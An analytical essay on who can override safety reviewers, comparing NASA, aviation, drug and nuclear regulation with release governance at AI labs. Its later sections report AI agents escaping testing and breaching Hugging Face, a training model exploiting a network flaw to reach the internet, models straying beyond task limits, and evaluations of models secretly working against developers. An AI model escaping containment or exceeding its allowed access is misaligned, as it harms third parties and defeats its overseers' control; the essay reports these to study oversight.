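NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, from about 2008, sets out the rules that followed. A programme manager who asks for relief from one of the authority's requirements must accept its answer, withdraw the request or appeal. An appeal moves up both chains of command, level by level, and can reach the administrator. A programme may waive stricter requirements it set for itself. If a programme added a margin to the required strength of a tank, for example, it could drop the margin, but it would need the authority's approval to go below the agency's figure.

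The same document contains a weaker rule for other disputes. A manager may generally go ahead "at risk" with a decision while a dissent is under review, as long as the next level up knows. That is reasonable for ordering parts, but an appeal against a launch is useless after the launch has happened.

These arrangements did not prevent the problems on the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2024. NASA had accepted the risk of thruster failures after unresolved problems on two uncrewed flights, and five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the space station. An independent investigation, described in The Space Review's *We failed them*, based its account of the organisation on 66 interviews. Some staff felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One compared disagreeing to "pushing a rock uphill". According to Aerospace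 America, the investigators concluded that NASA's wish for two crew providers had at times overridden technical concerns.

NASA eventually brought the capsule home empty, as the cautious side had wanted. But the burden of proof had shifted in much the same way as in 2003, even though NASA had since given its engineers formal authority over waivers.

### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the standards that US aircraft must meet, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Under a program called Organization Designation Authorization, some Boeing engineers decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design comply. They usually know the aircraft better than FAA officials do, but they work for Boeing, and in a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

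Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation by its majority staff, the House of Representatives' transport committee published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) quotes the committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing."

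In one such case, FAA specialists thought that fragments from a bursting engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables, and they wanted Boeing to protect the cables better. Boeing argued that a redesign so late in development was impractical, and FAA managers accepted this. In another case, Boeing had removed some of the copper foil that protects the 787's wings against lightning. The specialists rejected the change, but their managers allowed it. By then Boeing had built about 40 aircraft without the foil. A refusal would have cost far less before Boeing built them, so how easily a reviewer can refuse a change depends partly on how early the question arises.

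Neither override caused the crashes. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA staff didn't learn of the change. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) also lists Boeing's mistaken assumption that pilots who didn't know about the software could correct a malfunction. No manager had to overrule the specialists about MCAS, because the specialists never had the facts that might have led them to object.

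Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including changes to systems such as MCAS, and gives the FAA a say in which company employees may act on the agency's behalf. A supervisor at a manufacturer who interferes with those employees' work can face a civil penalty. The Act also set up an appeal process, open to both FAA certification staff and applicants, for disputes about whether a design complies. Officials handling an appeal may not have undisclosed private contact with the applicant about it.

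The law kept delegation, and the FAA can still widen or narrow it without asking Congress. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks.

### Medicines

The law gives the power to approve drugs to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who delegates it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Until 7 December 2011, Secretaries had left decisions on particular drugs to the agency, at least in public. That day, Secretary Kathleen Sebelius ordered the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, to refuse a request from the drug company Teva to sell Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive, without a prescription to buyers of any age. Hamburg and the FDA's reviewers thought the evidence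 supported the request. Sebelius wrote that about a tenth of girls can bear children by age 11, and that Teva had not shown that girls so young could understand the label and use the drug properly. Hamburg published her own conclusion the same day and disclosed that the Secretary had overruled her.

In *Tummino v. Hamburg* (2013), a case brought by women and advocacy groups, Judge Edward Korman ruled against the government. He found that the Secretary had overruled the FDA for political reasons, without scientific justification, and had departed from the agency's treatment of other drugs. The FDA does not normally demand separate data on the very few 11-year-olds who might buy a product. Korman didn't deny that a Secretary could overrule the agency, but he ordered it to allow sales without an age limit. The government appealed, then gave up, and in June 2013 the FDA approved Plan B One-Step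 for all ages. The override had lasted 18 months, and the Secretary could still do the same with another drug.

#### Elevidys

Peter Marks, the scientist who ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and gene therapies, twice overruled the agency's reviewers on Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which gradually destroys the muscles of young boys. In 2023 he approved it for four- and five-year-olds despite their objections. A larger trial then missed its main goal. On a 34-point scale of movement, treated boys improved by only 0.65 points more than those on a placebo, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. In June 2024 Marks overruled three review teams and two senior officials to extend the approval to most patients aged four and over, including some who could no longer walk. He relied on secondary measures, such as how quickly boys could stand up from the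 floor, and on a muscle protein that the therapy produces.

Marks explained his 2024 decision to overrule the reviewers in a memo that the FDA published, so outsiders could compare his argument with theirs. In 2025 two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure after treatment. The FDA asked the manufacturer to stop shipments in July, then allowed them to resume for boys who could walk, and in November restricted the approval to that group. The deaths make the 2024 decision look worse, but the reviewers had mainly objected that the drug might not work.

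An internal appeal can fail and still leave objections on the public record, as happened with Exondys 51, an earlier drug from the same company. When a senior FDA official decided to approve it in 2016, Ellis Unger, one of the managers she had overruled, appealed to the commissioner. The agency's scientific dispute board reviewed the matter, and the commissioner let the approval stand. The FDA published the record, including Unger's objections and the board's concerns about how the decision had been made.

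#### Overrides that restricted products

Marks's successor, Vinay Prasad, overruled staff in the other direction. In May 2025 FDA reviewers supported approving new Covid vaccines from Novavax and Moderna for everyone aged 12 and over. Prasad limited them to people over 65 and younger people with higher-risk conditions, arguing that the benefit to healthy people was uncertain. The memos became public some weeks later.

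In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine because the company had compared it with a standard vaccine instead of one recommended for older people. STAT, a medical news outlet, reported that Prasad had overruled staff who were ready to review it. About a week after Moderna made the refusal public, the agency accepted a revised application that the company had proposed. Moderna had the money and the motive to object publicly, whereas people who might be harmed by an approval usually don't yet know that they are at risk.

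### Nuclear power

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can send a contested application to a three-person licensing board, typically a lawyer and two technical experts, which hears evidence and rules on the dispute. The commissioners appoint the pool of board members, write the safety rules that the boards apply and can review the boards' decisions.

A dispute about nuclear waste tested this arrangement. In 2008 the Energy Department applied for a licence to bury waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Obama administration wanted to abandon the site, and in 2010 the department asked to withdraw the application. The board refused because it read the law as requiring the Commission to decide the application on its merits. The commissioners split two to two on whether to reverse the board, so its refusal stood. But they also told the board to close down the case because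 funding was short, and the Commission's chairman had already told staff to end their technical review.

A federal appeals court ordered the Commission in 2013 to resume work with the roughly $11 million it had left. That was too little to pay for a decision, and Congress hasn't supplied the rest, so the administration still got most of what it wanted even though the board won on the law.

President Trump's order of 23 May 2025 pushed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission towards approval. It told the Commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its rules and reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation carry some risk. If the Commission misses a deadline, a cap limits what it can charge the applicant for staff time. The order also directed the Commission to create a faster route for designs that the Energy or Defense Department has tested,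 reviewing them only for new risks. A companion order set up a programme for test reactors that come under the Energy Department's authority and need no licence from the Commission.

Three weeks later Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, without giving a cause, although Hanson had the same removal protection as the trade commissioners. In September another commissioner, Bradley Crowell, told senators that the administration could fire him on any given day.

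Since *Slaughter*, which let the president dismiss trade commissioners at will, the remaining nuclear commissioners can hardly count on protection from dismissal. Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026), in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*, noted that Justice Sotomayor named the nuclear commission among those likely to lose their independence. They also quoted Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor, who strongly doubted that the commission regulating electricity markets would again resist Trump's efforts to favour coal, as it did in his first term. That is only a prediction, and a commissioner could still refuse a licence and risk dismissal. But an administration that can set the deadlines, send some reactors elsewhere for approval and dismiss the commissioners will seldom need to override a particular decision.

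### Why anyone should have the power to override

Reviewers can be too cautious for understandable reasons. Suppose a treatment would save 100 lives in its first year but has a one in ten chance of killing 500 people. On average it would kill 50 people and save 100. If an official approves it and those 500 people die, she will face their families at a public hearing. If she refuses, 100 people will die of their disease, but nobody can connect their deaths to her. She therefore has a reason to refuse even when she has judged the odds correctly.

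This bias gets worse if a designer follows the Columbia Board's advice and gives the reviewer no responsibility for cost or delay. The advice is still good, because a reviewer who worries about the launch date will find reasons to call things safe, but somebody else then has to weigh what is lost by waiting.

The Artemis II moon mission shows how hard it is to judge caution in hindsight. The heat shield on an uncrewed 2022 test flight came back with unexpected damage. NASA changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere and decided to fly astronauts with a nearly identical shield. Wattles (2026), in *Artemis II's return to Earth will test Orion's biggest flaw*, reported that a group of former NASA employees opposed this decision. Charlie Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield expert, called the plan "crazy". Danny Olivas, who served on the independent team that reviewed the damage,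 considered the shield "deviant" but thought NASA understood the problem.

The crew came home safely in April 2026, and in October NASA (2026) said that further analysis confirmed the shield had performed as expected. This is better evidence than a safe landing alone, because engineers could compare the shield with their predictions, but it is NASA's assessment of its own decision. The critics were outsiders with no formal vote, so NASA didn't have to override them. If they had held a veto, they would have delayed a flight that succeeded.

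The other argument for overrides is that people accountable to voters should decide how much risk society accepts. Voters can remove a president whose ministers take bad risks, but they can't remove specialists. If specialists refuse a new reactor because they think society should accept less risk, they are making a choice they have no special right to make, and overruling them on that point is part of a minister's job.

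Executives' own biases weaken both arguments. Griffin needed to finish the space station, and a drug company's chief executive answers to shareholders. An override moves the decision from a reviewer who gets too little credit for approvals to an executive who may get too much. It also gives reviewers an excuse to approve or object carelessly, since the executive will decide anyway. The democratic argument is weaker still for companies, because the public doesn't elect their chief executives.

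Sebelius had the strongest democratic claim in these cases, and a court still threw out her decision. She presented it as a finding about evidence, but Korman thought her real reasons were political. If she had said that the government didn't want young girls to buy the drug without a doctor or parent, people could have debated that reason. She might also have lost faster, because the statutory test is whether a drug is safe and effective, and the statute doesn't mention parents. A good argument for requiring executives to state their true reasons is that doing so may reveal that the law doesn't let them act on those reasons.

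### Rules for recording and contesting an override

The power to override a reviewer should belong to one named person or body above both the reviewer and whoever asked for the release. NASA's system didn't meet this standard in 2006, because Administrator Michael Griffin made the final decision on an objection to his own schedule. In a company, a board committee is a better choice than the chief executive. The committee shouldn't be able to delegate the power, because it would probably soon pass to the head of product.

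The executive should sign a written override before the product is released, with the reviewer's findings attached in the reviewer's own words. NASA's flight certificate came to include part of this record almost by accident, when two officials crossed out a printed sentence. A form should have a space for refusal so that dissenters don't have to cross out its text.

An executive's reasons for an override matter more than the format in which she records them. If she disputes the facts, she should have to cite evidence or an error in the analysis, and get a second opinion from a specialist who doesn't work for her. If she accepts the facts and wants to take the risk, she should say what benefit justifies it, who will bear the harm if she is wrong, and what would make her stop. Griffin's decision would have needed both kinds of reason. Schedule pressure could justify risking an empty vehicle,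 but never changing an estimate of the risk. An override needs the same narrow scope and end date as a waiver, because the old waivers the Columbia Board found show that permissions can stay in force long after they were granted if nobody has to renew them.

An override should never be secret, and it should normally be published on the day of the decision, as it was with Plan B. A designer can allow the executive to remove details that can't be public, such as how to attack a system, if an outside body holds the full text and can say whether the cuts were justified.

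Publicity can also help a reviewer who has no veto, though it is hard to say how much. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, reports to Congress as well as to NASA's administrator. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III* described the panel's February 2026 warning that the planned moon landing combined too many untried steps. NASA announced the next day that Artemis III would instead test docking in Earth orbit. The agency must already have been planning the change, and the panel had raised many of the same concerns in earlier years.

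Appeals against blocking a product need different rules from appeals against releasing one. When an executive blocks a product, the applicant or would-be users have a reason to sue, as the plaintiffs did over Plan B. When an executive releases one, the applicant has no reason to sue, and the people it may harm often can't. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors who opposed looser rules for an abortion drug had no right to sue, because the rules didn't injure them. Appeals against a release should therefore naturally come from the reviewers themselves. Unger could appeal at the FDA, and the 2020 Act lets aviation specialists do something similar. Reviewers would need protection from being fired for appealing.

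An appeal against a release should also delay it, unless delay is itself dangerous. Ten working days would be enough for a prepared outside panel to check whether the executive had given a permitted reason and addressed the reviewer's evidence. The delay has to come before a rocket launches or people download an AI model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. With a drug, a regulator can still recall what remains on the shelves if the appeal succeeds late.

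## Judging the review bodies inside AI labs

Inside an AI company, the chief executive normally settles disputes over a release, and is often the person who wants it. Only the board of directors can overrule that decision, whereas a drug company can challenge an FDA refusal in court and NASA's administrator answers to Congress. The strength of a lab's safety review therefore depends largely on what powers the directors have, what information they receive and who chose them.

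### How a release moves through OpenAI

Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI began rewriting in August 2026, a release goes through five steps inside the company:

1. Staff run automated tests and compare the scores with levels that OpenAI chose in advance as signs of dangerous capability. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because an attacker may find a way past the refusals.
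2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from several departments, reads the results in a Capabilities Report. It decides whether the model has reached the High or Critical level, or asks for a closer investigation, such as attacks by human experts. The scores inform this judgement but don't settle it.
3. If the model has reached one of these levels, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains.
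4. The group recommends release, asks for more tests, or proposes stricter conditions. It may take account of dangerous models that rivals have already released. The chair makes any final decision the group needs.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation.

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above this process. The framework gives it only "visibility into processes" and the right to demand reports, and only the full board can reverse decisions. The committee has much more power under promises that OpenAI made to two state attorneys general in October 2025. OpenAI was converting its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose charter commits it to a public mission as well as profit, while a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding*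 (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit. A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and the committee can stop a release even when the model meets the company's risk thresholds.

OpenAI's committee can refuse a release even if it meets every criterion, so a chief executive can't get around the committee by loosening the criteria. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, which makes it hard to remove this power quietly.

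The memorandum leaves open whether the company must wait for the committee's approval before each release or may go ahead unless the committee objects. If the directors fail to act because they are busy or poorly informed, the company can't release under the first arrangement but can under the second. The contract may answer this, but the memorandum requires OpenAI only to give the contract to the attorney general, not to publish it.

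The committee's independence is also incomplete. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board, though he can attend its meetings and receives its safety information. At the time of the restructuring, every other director of the nonprofit also sat on the company's board, so they were supervising a company they helped run. California required that, within a year, one more director serve only on the nonprofit's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records an equivalent promise of two such directors, counting the chair. Neither promise requires the second director to join the safety committee.

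When the company's directors or the committee's members make safety decisions, they must disregard shareholders' profits and consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They therefore may not approve a release for the revenue, but a director can still favour an early release because she sincerely believes people will benefit from having the model sooner.

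Campaigners who had fought OpenAI's original restructuring plan called the result a substantial improvement, partly because the nonprofit could halt a release (Not For Private Gain, *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). The committee is a real check on paper, but it is harder to find out whether its members have used their power.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

At Anthropic, staff test a model and write up its risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, then decide whether the risks are acceptable. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, so one of the two people checking a release was also a leader of the research that produces the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily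 on risks that rivals already impose.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can appoint a majority of its directors. They could therefore replace a board that kept approving reckless releases, but this would be a slow response to an imminent release. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

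At both Google and Meta, employees judged products that their superiors wanted to sell. Under Google's framework of February 2025, a model that had reached a dangerous capability level could go on general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" found its safety case adequate. One such body was a council on advanced AI safety inside Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Under Meta's 2025 framework, the evidence went to senior decision-makers. Unless safeguards reduced the risk, Meta was to keep a "high" risk model inside the company and stop developing a "critical" risk one.

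| Question | OpenAI's advisory group | OpenAI's board committee | Anthropic's officer, board and Trust | Google DeepMind's councils | Meta's senior leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the decision come before the reviewer? | Normally, but leadership can decide without it | It can step in, but may not have to approve every release | Before the officer, yes. Before the board and Trust, only in some cases | Yes, once a model reaches a dangerous level | Yes |
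| Does a refusal bind? | No | Yes | The board can overrule the officer and the chief executive | Within the company's procedure, but superiors control the procedure | The leaders make the decision themselves |
| Who can change the criteria? | Leadership, on the group's advice | Its power to refuse does not depend on them | The board, after consulting the Trust | Google | Meta |
| Who appoints the reviewers? | Leadership, for one year | The nonprofit's board | The company chooses the officer, and trustees choose their successors | Google | Meta |
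| Can outsiders see and contest an override? | OpenAI explains major releases but doesn't undertake to publish rejected advice | The attorney general hears of changes to its authority, not of each decision | The public sees redacted risk reports, and some staff see the full text | Partly, through safety reports on models | Partly, through the same kind of report |

A strong board committee would be harder to create at Meta than at OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so directors who overruled him on a release would need his support to keep their seats. Google's founders have similar control over its parent company, but neither is its chief executive, so directors could overrule the chief executive if the founders agreed.

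### Releases that bypassed a joint safety board

In an earlier case, a company bypassed a review body it had helped set up. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had created a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve major releases of OpenAI's technology. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine containing the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Kokotajlo also said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the test. Microsoft first denied the claim about the test and later confirmed it.

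Keach Hagey's 2025 book on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes two further cases. Late in 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found approval for only one. The following year, according to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need the joint board's review. Murati asked the top lawyer, who said he had given no such advice.

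These accounts come partly from people who had fallen out with Altman, though Microsoft's confirmation supports the first. They don't show that any product was unsafe. But in each case the decision depended on whether a release had to go to the joint board at all, and nobody needed to overrule a refusal. Toner uncovered the problem because she asked for the paperwork. A committee that relies on management's summaries could have missed it, so a director should be able to get the approval record directly from the reviewers.

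### What OpenAI's reviewers did in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work and held back a model, which might suggest that its reviewers were strong. It based its 7 August warning about Astra's cyber capability on test results and expert assessments. Eleven days later it described changes to its safety practices, partly because agents running on another unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, and had also paused similar training meant for products for two weeks.

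The 2025 framework's halt rule for Critical models gave OpenAI a reason to stop. But the 7 August announcement attributes the conclusion about Astra only to "us", so the public can't tell whether management acted alone, followed the advisory group's recommendation or obeyed an order from the board committee.

The same uncertainty surrounds the release. OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed and says OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that only a small group of trusted testers received the strongest cyber functions. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists other restrictions,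 including stricter isolation and encryption of the saved copies of the model.

Two days would have been too short for a committee to begin its review, but the reviewers had known about the problem since at least early August. A partial release can also be a sensible response to a dangerous capability, since defenders can use Astra to find security flaws in their own systems. The public record doesn't show who judged the restrictions sufficient, or whether anyone in the advisory group disagreed.

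OpenAI paused work again after an incident on 20 September. A model in training used a flaw in the network's address system to get limited internet access, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's later account. At the end of the month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its tasks. OpenAI wrote in November that it holds models back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards", and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example. It did not say who had decided to hold that model back.

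The pauses and the shelved release slowed OpenAI while its rivals were releasing models, so they are evidence that somebody there takes the risks seriously. They are poor evidence of an independent check, because a chief executive who cared only about lawsuits and reputation might also have stopped after a public break-in at another company. OpenAI could remove much of this doubt by publishing, for each major release or pause, when the committee received the file, what the advisory group recommended and how the committee voted.

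In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the nonprofit to account for how it had handled the Hugging Face incident, including how quickly the company resumed work on the same models after fixing only some of the problems. The campaigners saw early signs that the nonprofit wasn't exercising enough oversight. They are critics of the restructuring and not neutral, but they were asking about the kind of decision for which the attorneys general had secured the committee's powers.

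#### Dangers before release

The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during testing, before any release. A reviewer who sees only finished products could not have stopped them. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to review a model partway through development if forecasts suggested a severe risk, but most of the procedure concerned deployment.

OpenAI has since extended its reviews to earlier stages. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, it wrote that structured safety documents "should be required" before any major reinforcement learning run continues. Its "aspirational" goal was for these to be safety cases, which are full arguments from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation or nuclear power. By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before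 it moved to outside customers. ITHome also described a control room that can stop a research job within 35 seconds of an order. The control room is useful only if somebody notices the problem and has authority to give the order, and OpenAI had learned of the July attack from its victim.

California sued OpenAI and its foundation on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its containment was inadequate. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators details of all the incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the state was singling out OpenAI over a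 problem every major lab had identified, and that the company had published independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

The suit suggests one way to enforce a voluntary procedure. When OpenAI (2026) published its legal compliance framework in May, it noted that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current law. Leadership might therefore ignore one of those practices without breaking any statute on AI. But California argues that OpenAI misled the public by describing safeguards it did not have. If a court agrees, a company could face penalties for describing a review process it doesn't follow, though it could avoid them by promising less.

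### When companies rewrite their own rules

In May 2025 Anthropic amended the security standard it was about to apply to Claude Opus 4 to exclude theft by certain employees with access to the systems that handle the model. It released Opus 4 under the amended standard about a week later. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drew attention to the timing. The change may have been right, since no company can easily stop a skilled insider, but an executive who had decided to release the model whether or not it met the original standard would have made the same change.

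Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. Its first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The 2026 version dropped that commitment for cases where Anthropic lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It also thought that no single company could meet some of the strictest security requirements without government help. Another argument for dropping the pledge is that a company that must stop when it finds a danger has a reason not to find it, and its testers will know that a bad result would force it to stop. With the pledge gone, Anthropic's staff can describe a risk candidly without triggering a shutdown.

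Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine he worried that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. The exception would let the pledge lapse just when a company was most tempted to take risks, because competition is likely to be fiercest when models are becoming dangerous quickly. A reviewer would also find the exception hard to apply, because whether Anthropic has a significant lead depends on what its rivals have built in secret.

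Anthropic's argument has some force as a claim about what one company should do, but it doesn't justify letting that company's managers judge alone whether the exception applies. Under Anthropic's established procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The trustees' advice provides some check, but requiring their consent to any change that loosens a requirement would provide a much stronger one. Their power to appoint directors can affect only later decisions.

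Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published a safety report some weeks later. Until then, outsiders could hardly contest the release because they didn't have the evidence. Google called the first version experimental, so whether it kept its promises may depend on whether making an experimental version public counts as a release.

### Meta's Oversight Board

In 2020, Meta's Oversight Board began reviewing the company's decisions to remove posts from Facebook and Instagram or leave them up. Users can appeal to the Board after exhausting Meta's own process, and Meta can refer cases itself. Meta must carry out the Board's rulings unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to but may reject.

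The Board's members are more secure in their positions than those of OpenAI's advisory group. They serve three-year terms, and Meta funds the Board through a separate trust, whose trustees can remove a member for breaking the Board's code of conduct but not for a decision. Meta still has control over the Board's budget, though it acts more slowly, because Meta decides whether to put more money into the trust.

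Meta's Oversight Board can take only a tiny share of the cases users send it. In 2022 it received nearly 1.3 million appeals and published 12 decisions, overturning Meta in about three-quarters of them. The Board picks difficult and important cases, so that rate doesn't apply to Meta's decisions on all posts. By the Board's own count, Meta had carried out or begun about three-quarters of the Board's more than 300 policy recommendations by 2025. That is a respectable record for an adviser, though small and large changes count equally.

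The Board's best-known case concerned Facebook's indefinite suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The Board upheld the suspension that May but found that Facebook's rules contained no indefinite penalty. It gave the company six months to choose a replacement, and Facebook set a suspension of two years. An independent body can thus refuse to approve an unclear decision and still leave the policy choice to the company.

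Meta showed the limits of this arrangement on 7 January 2025, when it announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. These changes affected far more posts than the Board could ever review, and Meta didn't need the Board's consent to make them. In April the Board criticised Meta for acting hastily and for publishing nothing about whether it had first studied the effects on human rights. The Board's earlier rulings stayed in force, but it now had to start from Meta's rewritten rules when judging new posts.

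A body like Meta's Oversight Board could make refusals to release a model binding on an AI lab, but it would have to decide before release. Nobody can recall a model's weights after people download them, whereas Meta can restore a wrongly deleted post months later. A lab also releases only a few major models a year, so changing the criteria before one release would be nearly as powerful as overruling the reviewer's decision. The Oversight Board's division of power would therefore protect an AI lab's reviewer much less than it protects a reviewer of posts.

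### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and on 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company might see overruled recommendations that it never published. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

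| Assessor | Main task at OpenAI | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, speaking mainly with employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower study than METR had proposed |
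| Transluce | Judge the quality of the tests OpenAI applies late in training | Six weeks, with no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that OpenAI hadn't kept Altman's promise. None of the four partners would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, which Zvi considered the main job of an embedded evaluator. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report reposted by Head Topics, OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it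 expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak with employees who aren't on the approved list.

The publication rules are better than critics might have feared. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

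Outside assessors may depend on employees' willingness to talk as much as on their contracts with the company. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, apparently over information shared with outside collaborators. It is unclear whether the dismissals were justified, but other employees may now be reluctant to tell an assessor about a disagreement over a release. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were bargaining for small improvements in access during his last week at the company, although Altman had already promised them employee-like access.

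Judged by the five questions, the assessors provide evidence but don't act as a check on release decisions. OpenAI doesn't have to submit releases to them, and they can't block one. It also agrees the scope of their work in advance, and their contracts end within months. The Information reported that Goodfire turned down a takeover offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which shows some independence. OpenAI and Transluce intend to start a second assessment in early 2027. It would come closer to being a check because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

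On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented the four assessments as support for its commitment to have its safety controls independently assessed.

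That description fits some of the work, since Apollo and METR will test whether monitoring catches bad behaviour. But a financial auditor examines internal records to check whether a company's accounts follow the rules. A comparable auditor of a release would read the reviewers' drafts and compare their recommendation with what the company did, and none of the four has that task. OpenAI already had a board committee before the accord. The requirement could change more at companies that had none, but a committee of Meta's board would still depend on Zuckerberg's votes.

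### Why executives keep the decision

A chief executive has some good reasons for wanting to make the final decision on a release. She can ask any engineer what a test result means, and she knows what customers need and what her rivals are about to release. Directors meet occasionally and mostly read what her staff send them. If an independent committee misunderstands a harmless result, it could hold back a model that hospitals or security teams would have used well. But a committee with its own technical staff and the power to question engineers without her permission can learn much of what she knows, so her better information is partly a reason to fund the committee.

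OpenAI's leaders also believe that release itself can make people safer. In an essay quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, compared AI to cars, which society made safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people went on driving. On this view, a cautious committee could delay the experience that society needs to adapt. The argument is reasonable for harms that people can observe and correct, but much weaker for the harms in OpenAI's own framework, which are either immediate or irreversible.

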